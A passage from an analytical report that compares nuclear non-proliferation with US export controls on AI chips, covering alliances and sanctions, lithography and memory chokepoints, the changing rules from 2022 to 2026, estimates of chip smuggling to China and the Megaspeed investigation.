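Jenkins gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty more credit than Kemp does. He argues that members see a shared benefit in keeping their neighbours free of nuclear weapons, and that some may fear attack if they try to build one. By his count in 2014, only nine countries were known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining, and all but Iraq and Syria had stopped well short of a weapon. That last claim seems to conflict with the case of North Korea, which left the treaty and built a bomb. Even so, nine is a small share of the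 treaty's members.

### Alliances, sanctions and norms

By 1960, American analysts had noticed that alliances mattered. In a forecast that year, the CIA listed Italy, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Canada and others as able to build a bomb, but judged that none of them was interested. Yusuf attributes their lack of interest to trust in American protection through NATO. In the 1970s, many experts thought Japan was certain to build a bomb unless the United States renewed its promise to protect it. By the early 1980s, most expected Japan not to build one.

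Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear grants at the charity Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that security guarantees were transactional. A country that wanted NATO or the Soviet Union to protect it had to give up its own nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed those of its Warsaw Pact allies. The guarantees worked only for countries that had a powerful protector and trusted it. Pakistan and Israel had friends but no such guarantee, and both built nuclear weapons.

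Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work mainly as a threat. A government that would suffer badly from them is likely to give up before anyone imposes them, so they mostly fall on governments that have already decided to endure them. On this view, sanctions look less effective than they are because the failures are visible, as when North Korea kept its bomb and Iran kept enriching, while the successes are countries that quietly dropped a project or never began one. This is plausible, but it makes the policy hard to test, because a country that feared sanctions looks the same from outside as one that had no interest in the bomb.

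The same difficulty affects claims about norms, the shared sense that responsible countries don't seek nuclear weapons. Robichaud thinks norms may matter more than alliances, controls or sanctions. Only 57 countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by the end of 1970. China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all stayed out at first, and Robichaud calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier". Latin American countries went further by creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, which all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. Governments could join such zones to reassure their neighbours and avoid an arms race none of them wanted.

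Brazil and Argentina are better evidence that the norm against nuclear weapons changed minds than the treaty's long list of members, because a government that doesn't want a bomb loses little by signing. Both countries had kept the option of building one open for years, but they accepted inspections and joined the treaty in the 1990s, after civilian governments had replaced their military rulers.

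Motives can also change in the other direction. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) argues that the present system rewards countries that build nuclear weapons and endangers those that obey the rules. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after 1994, and Russia later invaded it. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and was overthrown and killed in 2011, after NATO bombed his forces. Israel and the United States have bombed Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, but nobody has attacked North Korea since it built them. Other factors shaped each case, but a frightened government could easily conclude that it needs a nuclear weapon. If many did, Kemp's findings suggest that export controls alone would not hold them back for long.

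### Which explanation fits which countries

The explanations mostly apply to different countries, so they compete less than the academic debate suggests.

| What the country did | Examples | What best explains the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Had the industry but never launched a full weapons project | Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden, West Germany | Alliances, trade ties, norms and lack of military need |
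| Launched a project but did not get a bomb | Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia | Poor management, foreign pressure or war, with controls adding to the cost in some cases |
| Launched a project after 1970 and built a bomb | North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa | A determined government, which controls could at most delay |

Countries in the first row account for most of the gap between the forecasts and today's nine nuclear states. Export controls had little influence on their decisions, since several of them supplied nuclear technology themselves. Enrichment has also spread slowly in large part because countries chose not to pursue it. Even Sweden, which developed centrifuge technology, fuels its reactors with uranium enriched abroad.

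Controls probably matter most for governments that are undecided. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who led Pakistan in the 1970s, said his people would "eat grass or leaves" to get a bomb, and higher costs were unlikely to stop him. A government with a weaker motive might drop the idea if it faced ten more years of expense and the risk of discovery. Robichaud similarly argues that the different policies reinforce each other, because controls and sanctions make a bomb more costly while alliances make it less useful. Export controls may therefore be part of the reason some countries did not pursue a bomb. Showing this would take records of what their leaders discussed, since the lack of a bomb doesn't prove that controls played a role.

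When a government is already committed to building a nuclear weapon, the value of delay depends on what happens in the meantime. By Hymans's dates, Libya sought a bomb for 33 years and gave up without one, after long sanctions and secret talks with Britain and the United States. North Korea's rulers never lost their reasons for wanting a bomb, and they built one after almost as long.

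## How far are AI chips like enriched uranium?

AI chips are more like the machines that enrich uranium than like uranium itself. A few companies make the best chips, and China, which has the strongest reason to copy them, is years behind. But chips are used across the whole economy and fall behind newer models within a few years, and inspectors can't measure anything in them comparable to uranium's enrichment level. Controls on chips can delay a rival, but they can't separate peaceful from dangerous use as clearly as controls on uranium do.

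### From ore to model

Sastry and colleagues compare the two production chains. Uranium ore becomes yellowcake, and then low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. In the AI chain, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above a level of capability that worries a government. The steps in both chains are slow and expensive, and officials could in principle monitor them. Both chains also have numerical measures of quality, such as the percentage of uranium-235 and the number of operations a chip performs per watt.

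In this scheme, a chip corresponds to yellowcake and a very capable model to highly enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues correct this comparison in a footnote. Yellowcake is the material that enrichment processes, whereas a chip processes data. A chip in use is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

This correction changes which part of the nuclear record is relevant. IAEA inspectors mostly track uranium itself, which they can weigh and seal. Nobody could track data or finished models the same way, because people can copy both. That leaves only the machinery to control, so the closest nuclear precedent for chip controls is the attempt to restrict centrifuges, which had mixed results. Khan took centrifuge know-how to Pakistan, and Kemp found that most of the countries he studied developed centrifuges without outside help. Chip controls can do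 better only if advanced chips are much harder to make than a basic centrifuge.

### Lithography machines

AI chips do seem to be much harder to make than enriched uranium, mainly because of the lithography machines that use light to print the pattern of a chip's circuits onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced type uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML has produced a commercial version. Chipmakers can partly substitute older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, but at higher cost and with more faulty chips. ASML also had 98.7% of the market for the best DUV machines in 2024.

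The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* explains why ASML has no competitor in EUV. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. The part of the German firm Zeiss that makes the optics supplies only ASML. An industry consortium began commercial development in 1997, but chipmakers didn't use EUV for mass production until 2019. The Japanese companies Canon and Nikon failed to make the technology profitable. ASML survived more than a decade of expensive development before mass production began because its customers TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it.

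The AI Futures Project uses this history to estimate when China could make advanced chips on its own EUV machines at commercial scale. One method adds the 23 years between the 1997 consortium and the first commercial 5-nanometre chips in 2020 to the start of China's own effort. Depending on whether that effort began in 2015 or 2021, the estimate falls between 2038 and 2044. The other method compares a Chinese prototype from 2025 with the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, and gives 2037 to 2039. The two methods together give 2032 to 2038 for DUV machines good enough to make China's current best chips.

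These dates are based on the history of one company. China could be faster because it knows which approach worked, has hired former ASML employees and has a state fund with about $48 billion to invest in chips. Its engineers can also use AI, which ASML's could not in the 2010s, though the AI Futures Project is very uncertain how large that advantage is. China could also be slower, because a new machine improves only through long use in a working factory, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use domestic machines that are worse than ASML's. China's suppliers of optics and specialised chemicals also have much less experience.

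Chinese companies promise much earlier dates. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the start-up Langdao Silex has unveiled a prototype EUV light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. The prototype reportedly performs far below what a chip factory needs, and experts doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives 2028 as the target for making chips with China's EUV prototype and 2030 as a more realistic date.

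The early and late dates may both be right, because making a first working chip is very different from mass production. ASML had early EUV machines for 13 years before its customers used them commercially. Even with older technology, China makes about five lithography machines a year, according to James, while ASML makes 130.

A different technology could also get around the barrier, as centrifuges did when they replaced the huge diffusion plants. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing hope to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator, and an American company is working on a similar idea. The AI Futures Project is very sceptical of such efforts for now, because producing the light is only a small part of building a commercial machine.

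### Chip factories

Nvidia designs chips but pays other companies to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC had 73% of the contract chip manufacturing market in the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. The figure covers simple chips as well as advanced ones.

The industry names each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more densely packed circuits. TSMC is no longer the only company with the newest generation. Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm products to market in early 2026, before TSMC's first was due, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Samsung has been slow to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. Advanced manufacturing capacity for AI was still scarce in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches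 US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), so a large customer that TSMC refused would have trouble finding another manufacturer quickly.

Manufacturing is concentrated partly because engineers learn to raise yields by making chips in large numbers. The company with the most orders gains the most experience and has the most money for the next factory. TSMC's revenue was $122 billion in 2025, while that of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was about $8 billion in 2024. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which engineers can take with them to a new employer. SMIC became a serious competitor after it hired Liang Mong Song and other engineers who had worked at TSMC and Samsung.

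SMIC's best mass-produced chips are in the 7 nm class, which TSMC began making in 2018. They have about half the circuit density of the chips TSMC is making for Nvidia's newest products, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Because SMIC can't buy EUV machines, Epoch AI expects it to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. How soon SMIC can catch up depends mostly on when China gets better lithography machines.

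### High-bandwidth memory

An AI chip sits idle much of the time unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory supplies data faster by using a stack of memory chips right beside the processor, joined to it by thousands of tiny connections. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Few companies can make it because a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack.

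Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main limit on China's production of AI chips in 2026. The best Chinese version is two generations behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them this year, but only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half of the total will use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest will use foreign memory from a stockpile that is nearly exhausted.

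China will probably overcome this obstacle before the one in lithography. Its largest memory maker, CXMT, could process 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and the consultancy SemiAnalysis expects that capacity to reach 100,000 in 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

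### Chip design

Design is the weakest of the four chokepoints, because it requires skilled engineers but no factory. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and so do Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon in China. Nvidia keeps its lead partly through software, because developers have spent years writing programs for its chips, and adapting those programs to another company's chips takes a lot of work. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete the training and went back to Nvidia chips.

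Huawei's best chip has about half the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts the best Chinese chips closer to what Nvidia sold about five years ago.

The difference in total output is larger still, because Huawei makes fewer chips and each one does less. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also arrives at 4%, even though it assumes half a million more Huawei chips. The Council supports export controls, but its assumptions about Huawei's production are generous.

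Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks such figures underestimate China. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he rejected the comparison with enriched uranium because an AI chip is something the Chinese "can make themselves". He argued that China has plenty of electricity and can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Huawei already sells a system that links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent, and plans one with 8,192.

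However, Huawei can only make up for its chips' lower quality if it can produce enough of them. Under very favourable assumptions about memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Huang is right that China can make AI chips, but it can't yet make nearly enough to replace Nvidia's.

### Comparing the two technologies

| | Uranium enrichment | AI chips |
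|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Four companies have more than 99% of capacity, but about a dozen countries can enrich | One maker of EUV machines, one dominant manufacturer, three main memory makers, several designers |
| Cost of entry | Billions of dollars for a commercial plant, much less for a small one | Tens of billions of dollars and decades of work to make the best chips, about $40,000 to buy one |
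| Detectability | Uranium is radioactive and leaves traces, but centrifuge plants can be small | Chips emit no radiation, but large data centres are easy to see |
| Telling civilian from military use | Inspectors can measure the enrichment level | The same chip and often the same model can do both |
| Useful life | Practically unlimited for the uranium | A few years at the leading edge |
| Breadth of use | Mainly power stations, naval and research reactors, and weapons | Nearly every industry |

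Chips look easier to control by number of suppliers, because only one company performs some steps in the supply chain. The main chip companies are in the United States or in places friendly to it, whereas Russia has the largest share of enrichment. This makes it easier for chip suppliers to agree on restrictions, but those restrictions are aimed at China, another great power. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, even though they were rivals.

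The cost of entry depends on whether a country wants to make chips or only use them. Few countries could afford to build the whole supply chain, and money alone has not yet been enough for China to do so. A small company can afford a few chips, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands. At $40,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $800 million, not counting the building or electricity. Most of the world's governments and companies are therefore too small to train such a model, regardless of export rules.

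Individual chips are harder to track than uranium. Customs officers can't find them with radiation detectors, and chips leave no dust for inspectors to collect. Sastry and colleagues suggest using serial numbers and a registry instead, which would depend on each sale being recorded honestly. Large data centres are much easier to find because they need so much power, but outsiders who find one don't know what its chips are doing. American analysts similarly knew about the Soviet site at Novouralsk but missed the centrifuges inside.

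The comparison is weakest on separating civilian from military use. The line between reactor fuel and weapon-grade uranium is partly a convention, but inspectors can measure which side of it a sample is on. AI has no such measure. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists design medicines but could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison. Operators also have to reconfigure an enrichment plant before it can make weapons material, which inspectors can notice, whereas a data centre can switch tasks by loading different software.

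Mistakes in controlling enriched uranium matter for longer than mistakes in controlling chips. Uranium-235 takes about 700 million years to lose half its atoms to radioactive decay, so Iran's missing stock will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is now. Chips that reach the wrong buyer give a smaller advantage each year, because newer chips do much more work. By Epoch AI's figures, the average AI chip Nvidia sells in 2026 does the work of nearly four H100s.

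But old chips still work. Huang told Patel that developers had trained most of today's models on the generation of chips that includes the H100. The compute needed to keep up with developers of leading AI models keeps growing, whereas a uranium bomb takes no more uranium-235 today than it did in 1945. A country with old chips can still reproduce what others achieved a few years earlier, and better methods reduce the compute this takes over time. A rule that defines advanced chips by a fixed level of performance soon becomes outdated, so Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such rules at least once a year.

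### Three objections to the comparison

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that these differences are too large for nuclear policy to be a useful model. The most convincing of its three reasons is the breadth of AI's uses. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and nuclear technology still matters politically mainly because of the bomb. AI is useful in banking, medicine, software and almost every other field, so restricting it does far more harm, and the countries that lose access have more reason to develop their own.

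Huang makes the same argument more bluntly in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*. He says a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommends them to his family, which he wouldn't do with atomic bombs. This is a reason not to ban all such chips, which nobody serious proposes. Sastry and colleagues would control only the high-end chips in data centres, not the ones in home computers. Even so, those high-end chips mostly do ordinary business work, so a regulator would have to find a few dangerous uses among very many harmless ones. Nuclear exporters face a similar problem with industrial machinery, and they handle it with licences instead of bans.

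AI Frontiers also argues that AI has no input that a group of suppliers can fully deny to others. It expects the lead of companies such as ASML and TSMC to be temporary, and points out that chips have reached China despite the controls. Nuclear technology, it says, depends instead on scarce raw materials found in only a few places. But the scarce input is the industry to enrich uranium, not the ore. Several countries built that industry without help, so suppliers could never fully deny others the ability to enrich either.

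A better reason to think chips are harder to deny is that AI developers can often work around a shortage. They can replace the best chips with more of the second-best, or with a more efficient way of training. Both take extra money or research, and Chinese developers say that lack of compute holds them back, but a shortage of chips only makes an AI project slower or more expensive. A bomb-maker can't replace highly enriched uranium with a larger amount of natural uranium, whatever the design, so a uranium bomb is impossible without enough enriched uranium.

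The remaining objection is that the two technologies are valuable to their owners in different ways. AI Frontiers observes that even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas the value of AI, like that of electricity or the combustion engine, depends on how good it is and how much of it a country has. The article allows one possible exception, an AI so far beyond human ability that whoever built it first would have a lasting advantage, but considers this unproven.

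This difference doesn't clearly count against chip controls. A government that blocks 90% of the material a country seeks for a bomb has still failed if the rest is enough for one weapon, but blocking 90% of the AI chips a country seeks leaves it with much less AI. Patel made this point to Huang about hacking, where a million copies of a capable model are more dangerous than a thousand. Success is harder to define for chip controls, though. Nuclear policy can be judged by whether a country has the bomb, but no particular number of chips would show that a country had been kept safely behind.

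### Controls that buy time

The usual reply to all three objections is that controls don't have to be complete to be useful. AI Frontiers itself accepts that export controls give the country imposing them "a window of time before competitors catch up", though it doubts they can stop the technology from spreading. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest that controls may affect when a given capability spreads rather than whether it does, because more people will be able to afford it as chips and training methods improve. They want societies to use the delay to prepare defences.

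Patel gave Huang the recent example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. Patel said that because Anthropic built such a model first, it could delay the release for a month while American companies used the model to repair their systems. If a Chinese developer had been first, he added, those companies might have had no warning. Huang answered that China already has enough compute to create the dangers Patel described, and that talking to Chinese researchers would do more to prevent misuse.

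Huang and Patel disagree mainly about whether a little more compute matters once a country has a lot. Huang may be right about any single capability, since a country with 4% of Nvidia's output can still train one strong model by concentrating its chips. Patel has the better argument about timing and scale. A developer with fewer chips has to run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, and will usually reach a new capability later.

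The length of the delay is uncertain, because being four years behind in chips doesn't mean being four years behind in AI. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that people could already download many models only one generation behind the best. AI Frontiers argues that if models like these are good enough for most business, crime and military work, governments have less need for restricted chips. In that case, the delay helps most with dangers that appear first in the most advanced models and that others can prepare for quickly, such as flaws in software.

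### The internet, encryption and genetic engineering

Vermeer (2024) compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as precedents for governing AI in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
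| Dual-use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical items to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of these answers are debatable. Genetic engineering has a "no" for dual-use because Vermeer leaves out biological weapons, and the "no" for the internet's risks describes its early years. The comparison is still useful because each technology led to a different kind of control.

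The internet's designers saw few dangers to human safety, so they shared their work openly and let technical groups set the rules by consensus. Some AI researchers want the same openness. Vermeer replies that these researchers would have to explain how an open approach would deal with hostile states and competition between countries, problems the internet's founders didn't have to consider.

Past attempts to control encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, show the risks of trying to control software. The American government tried to limit exports of strong encryption, but the methods spread anyway, and it was legally doubtful whether officials could stop people from publishing them, given the country's protection of free speech. Companies also sold deliberately weakened versions abroad. In 2023 researchers found security flaws connected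 with that practice in a radio system that emergency services use around the world.

Scientists led the effort to control genetic engineering. In the early 1970s they worried that altered microbes might cause cancer, and voluntarily stopped some experiments. About 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on conditions for starting again. Researchers everywhere respected the pause. This worked because the group was small and the questions were mostly technical. Agreement was weaker by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, against his own country's rules. Vermeer notes that when campaigners called for a pause in AI development in a 2023 letter, even many people who had signed it ignored the call.

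Vermeer concludes that the right way to govern AI depends on how the technology develops. Nuclear-style controls suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. If people can build dangerous AI cheaply on ordinary computers, agreement among researchers and companies, as in genetic engineering, may work better than strict controls. Today's leading models mostly fit the nuclear description during training, because training takes so many advanced chips. Once someone publishes a model's weights, controlling it is more like controlling encryption. Vermeer also argues that nuclear-style rules depend on broad agreement about the danger. Hiroshima and the nuclear tests that followed helped create that agreement for nuclear weapons, but governments and experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

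## Have export controls on AI chips worked?

Export controls have probably slowed China's progress in AI and left its companies short of computing power, but they have not stopped China from building capable models. The size of the effect is uncertain. The United States has loosened and tightened its rules several times since 2022, and many restricted chips appear to have reached China anyway. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent such chips in other countries. A new American rule now limits this, but it took effect too recently to judge its results.

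### What would count as success?

The controls could aim to stop China from building advanced AI, to delay it, to make it cost more, or to keep the United States ahead. They could fail to stop China and still achieve the other aims, just as nuclear export controls slowed some weapons programmes that they couldn't prevent.

Many American strategists mainly want to stay ahead of China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the controls as half of a strategy. The other half is to build more computing power in the United States and partner countries. On this view, the measure of success is the gap between American and Chinese computing power. Analysts can estimate that gap, but it doesn't show what the controls alone have achieved, because it would widen if American companies built data centres faster, even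 if the controls had no effect.

### Four years of changing rules

The first rule, dated 7 October 2022, restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, widened the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's operations outside China, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory to the restrictions.

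In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule that sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none, and most others faced limits. The American research firm Rhodium Group inferred in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) that one aim was to concentrate the training of leading models in the United States and trusted partner countries.

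Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the country-tier rule and would replace it, but the replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile, companies were unsure which older requirements still applied. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to issue guidance that Chinese companies still needed licences wherever they operated.

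The administration had by then loosened another part of the controls, which covered sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an improved version of the H100, and of equivalent or weaker chips. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse applications to sell these chips. Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they have considered each application on its merits, provided the chip was already on sale in the United States. The government also arranged to take a share of the revenue. Critics cited in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* warned that American companies might be financing Chinese AI that would later displace their own.

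Ten months later the administration tightened the rules again. These reversals make the controls hard to evaluate because no version stayed in force long enough for its effects to become clear.

### The rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, the controls focused on who received a chip rather than who used it over the internet. A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in a foreign data centre. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 American officials were studying how widespread this was, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

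The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, although Johnson described it as covering data centres inside those countries.

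The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. About 750 H100 chips provide that much. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also affects customers far too small to train one.

The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that already had such customers must obtain one by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Officials will decide licence applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban the service. It also exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, because the Commerce Department doesn't consider them as great a threat to national security.

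Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers more likely than most countries to let chips through to buyers elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the shipment.

Businesses do much of the checking. Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Factories also have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for a foreign designer falls outside the controls. Nuclear exporters face similar duties when they sell industrial machinery, but a machine tool usually stays with its buyer. A data centre can change customers without moving any equipment, so a check made at the sale can soon go out of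 date.

Businesses reacted quickly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. These reports cover only the rule's first two weeks, when companies were still working out what it allowed. Shipments may recover once officials begin granting licences.

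### How many restricted chips reached China?

Nobody has a reliable count of the restricted chips that have reached China. American prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). The charges are good evidence that officials believe the trade is large, but they do not reliably show its total size, because the number of cases also depends on how hard investigators look.

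In the largest recent estimate, Nanos and colleagues believe that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, about the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, ended up in China. They compared the number of chips exported from the countries that make them with the number in known data centres outside China, and found too few data centres to account for the exports. From public trade statistics alone, they estimate that suspicious shipments in 2026 were worth about $11 billion or more.

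If the estimate is right, diverted chips matter as much to China as its own chip industry does. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. Huawei's entire 2026 production, about 1.5 million chips with at most half an H100's performance each, would provide the computing power of at most 750,000 H100s.

But Nanos and colleagues rely partly on private data that outsiders can't check. The customs category they use also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, and trade statistics from different countries rarely match even when nobody is smuggling. They accept both points but argue that the shipments' average price is too high for ordinary servers. Their evidence makes large-scale diversion likely, but their figure could be far off.

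Rented chips should be counted separately, because many Chinese companies that used them were probably obeying the law. In the November rule, the Commerce Department made claims that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" about whether some earlier arrangements were legal. Courts may eventually have to decide which were.

### The Megaspeed affair

The best-known diversion case involves Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that supplies AI computing power. According to the joint statement, the Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation.

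On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Officials will normally refuse these seven a licence. The department cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not state that any diversion had occurred.

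The American and Singaporean investigations were still open the next day (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). By 1 December prosecutors had announced no charges.

Other claims about the affair remain allegations. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. American officials reportedly suspect she has links to Chinese intelligence, but they have published no proof. Elon Musk and David Sacks, two of President Trump's technology advisers, have cast doubt on that suspicion.

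Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce Department's investigators in August 2025, according to unnamed officials cited by the New York Times (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). Other reports claim the department then paused its inquiry and delayed the blacklisting for months. The department says it acted "strictly by the book".

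Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November at Trump's urging. Trump, citing the attorney general, said there was no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Several congressional investigations continue, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026).

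Even leaving the allegations aside, enforcement was slow. By the official dates, about two years passed between the start of the investigation and the blacklisting. The delay probably made little difference to Nvidia's direct sales, which should have ended in June 2025, but other suppliers could still legally deal with Megaspeed. A two-year delay also does more harm with chips than with nuclear equipment, because a chip is most valuable in its first few years.

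### How the record measures up

The controls have failed if their aim was to stop China from developing advanced AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as one of OpenAI's best reasoning models of the time. The Cipher Brief attributes R1's performance to more efficient methods rather than the best chips. R1 is weaker evidence that the controls have failed in their other aims, because a country short of chips can still concentrate them on a few strong models.

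There is better evidence of delay. Chan, a China specialist, told a congressional committee that Chinese AI companies can't match the amount of computing power their American competitors use. He gave the export controls as one reason, along with the weakness and scarcity of Chinese chips and a lack of money. The controls didn't cause the lack of money, but they probably contribute to the weakness of Chinese chips, because China can't buy the machines it needs to make better ones.

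The controls have also burdened both countries. Chinese developers have put a lot of work into getting more from fewer chips, but that work has made their models cheaper to run. American companies pay to comply with the rules and may lose customers to foreign competitors, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. This report has no estimate that establishes which country has lost more.

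The United States has kept a large lead in computing power. Feith, who supports the controls, writes in a Hudson Institute article that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. But the lead is smaller if it is measured by the chips Chinese companies can use, rather than those China can make. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia will produce at least 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Rhodium Group estimates that, without stricter enforcement, the United States would have only about 6 times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies can use. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker. Even so, much of the difference between them probably comes from foreign chips that Chinese companies have bought, rented or smuggled.

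### Two possible futures for the compute gap

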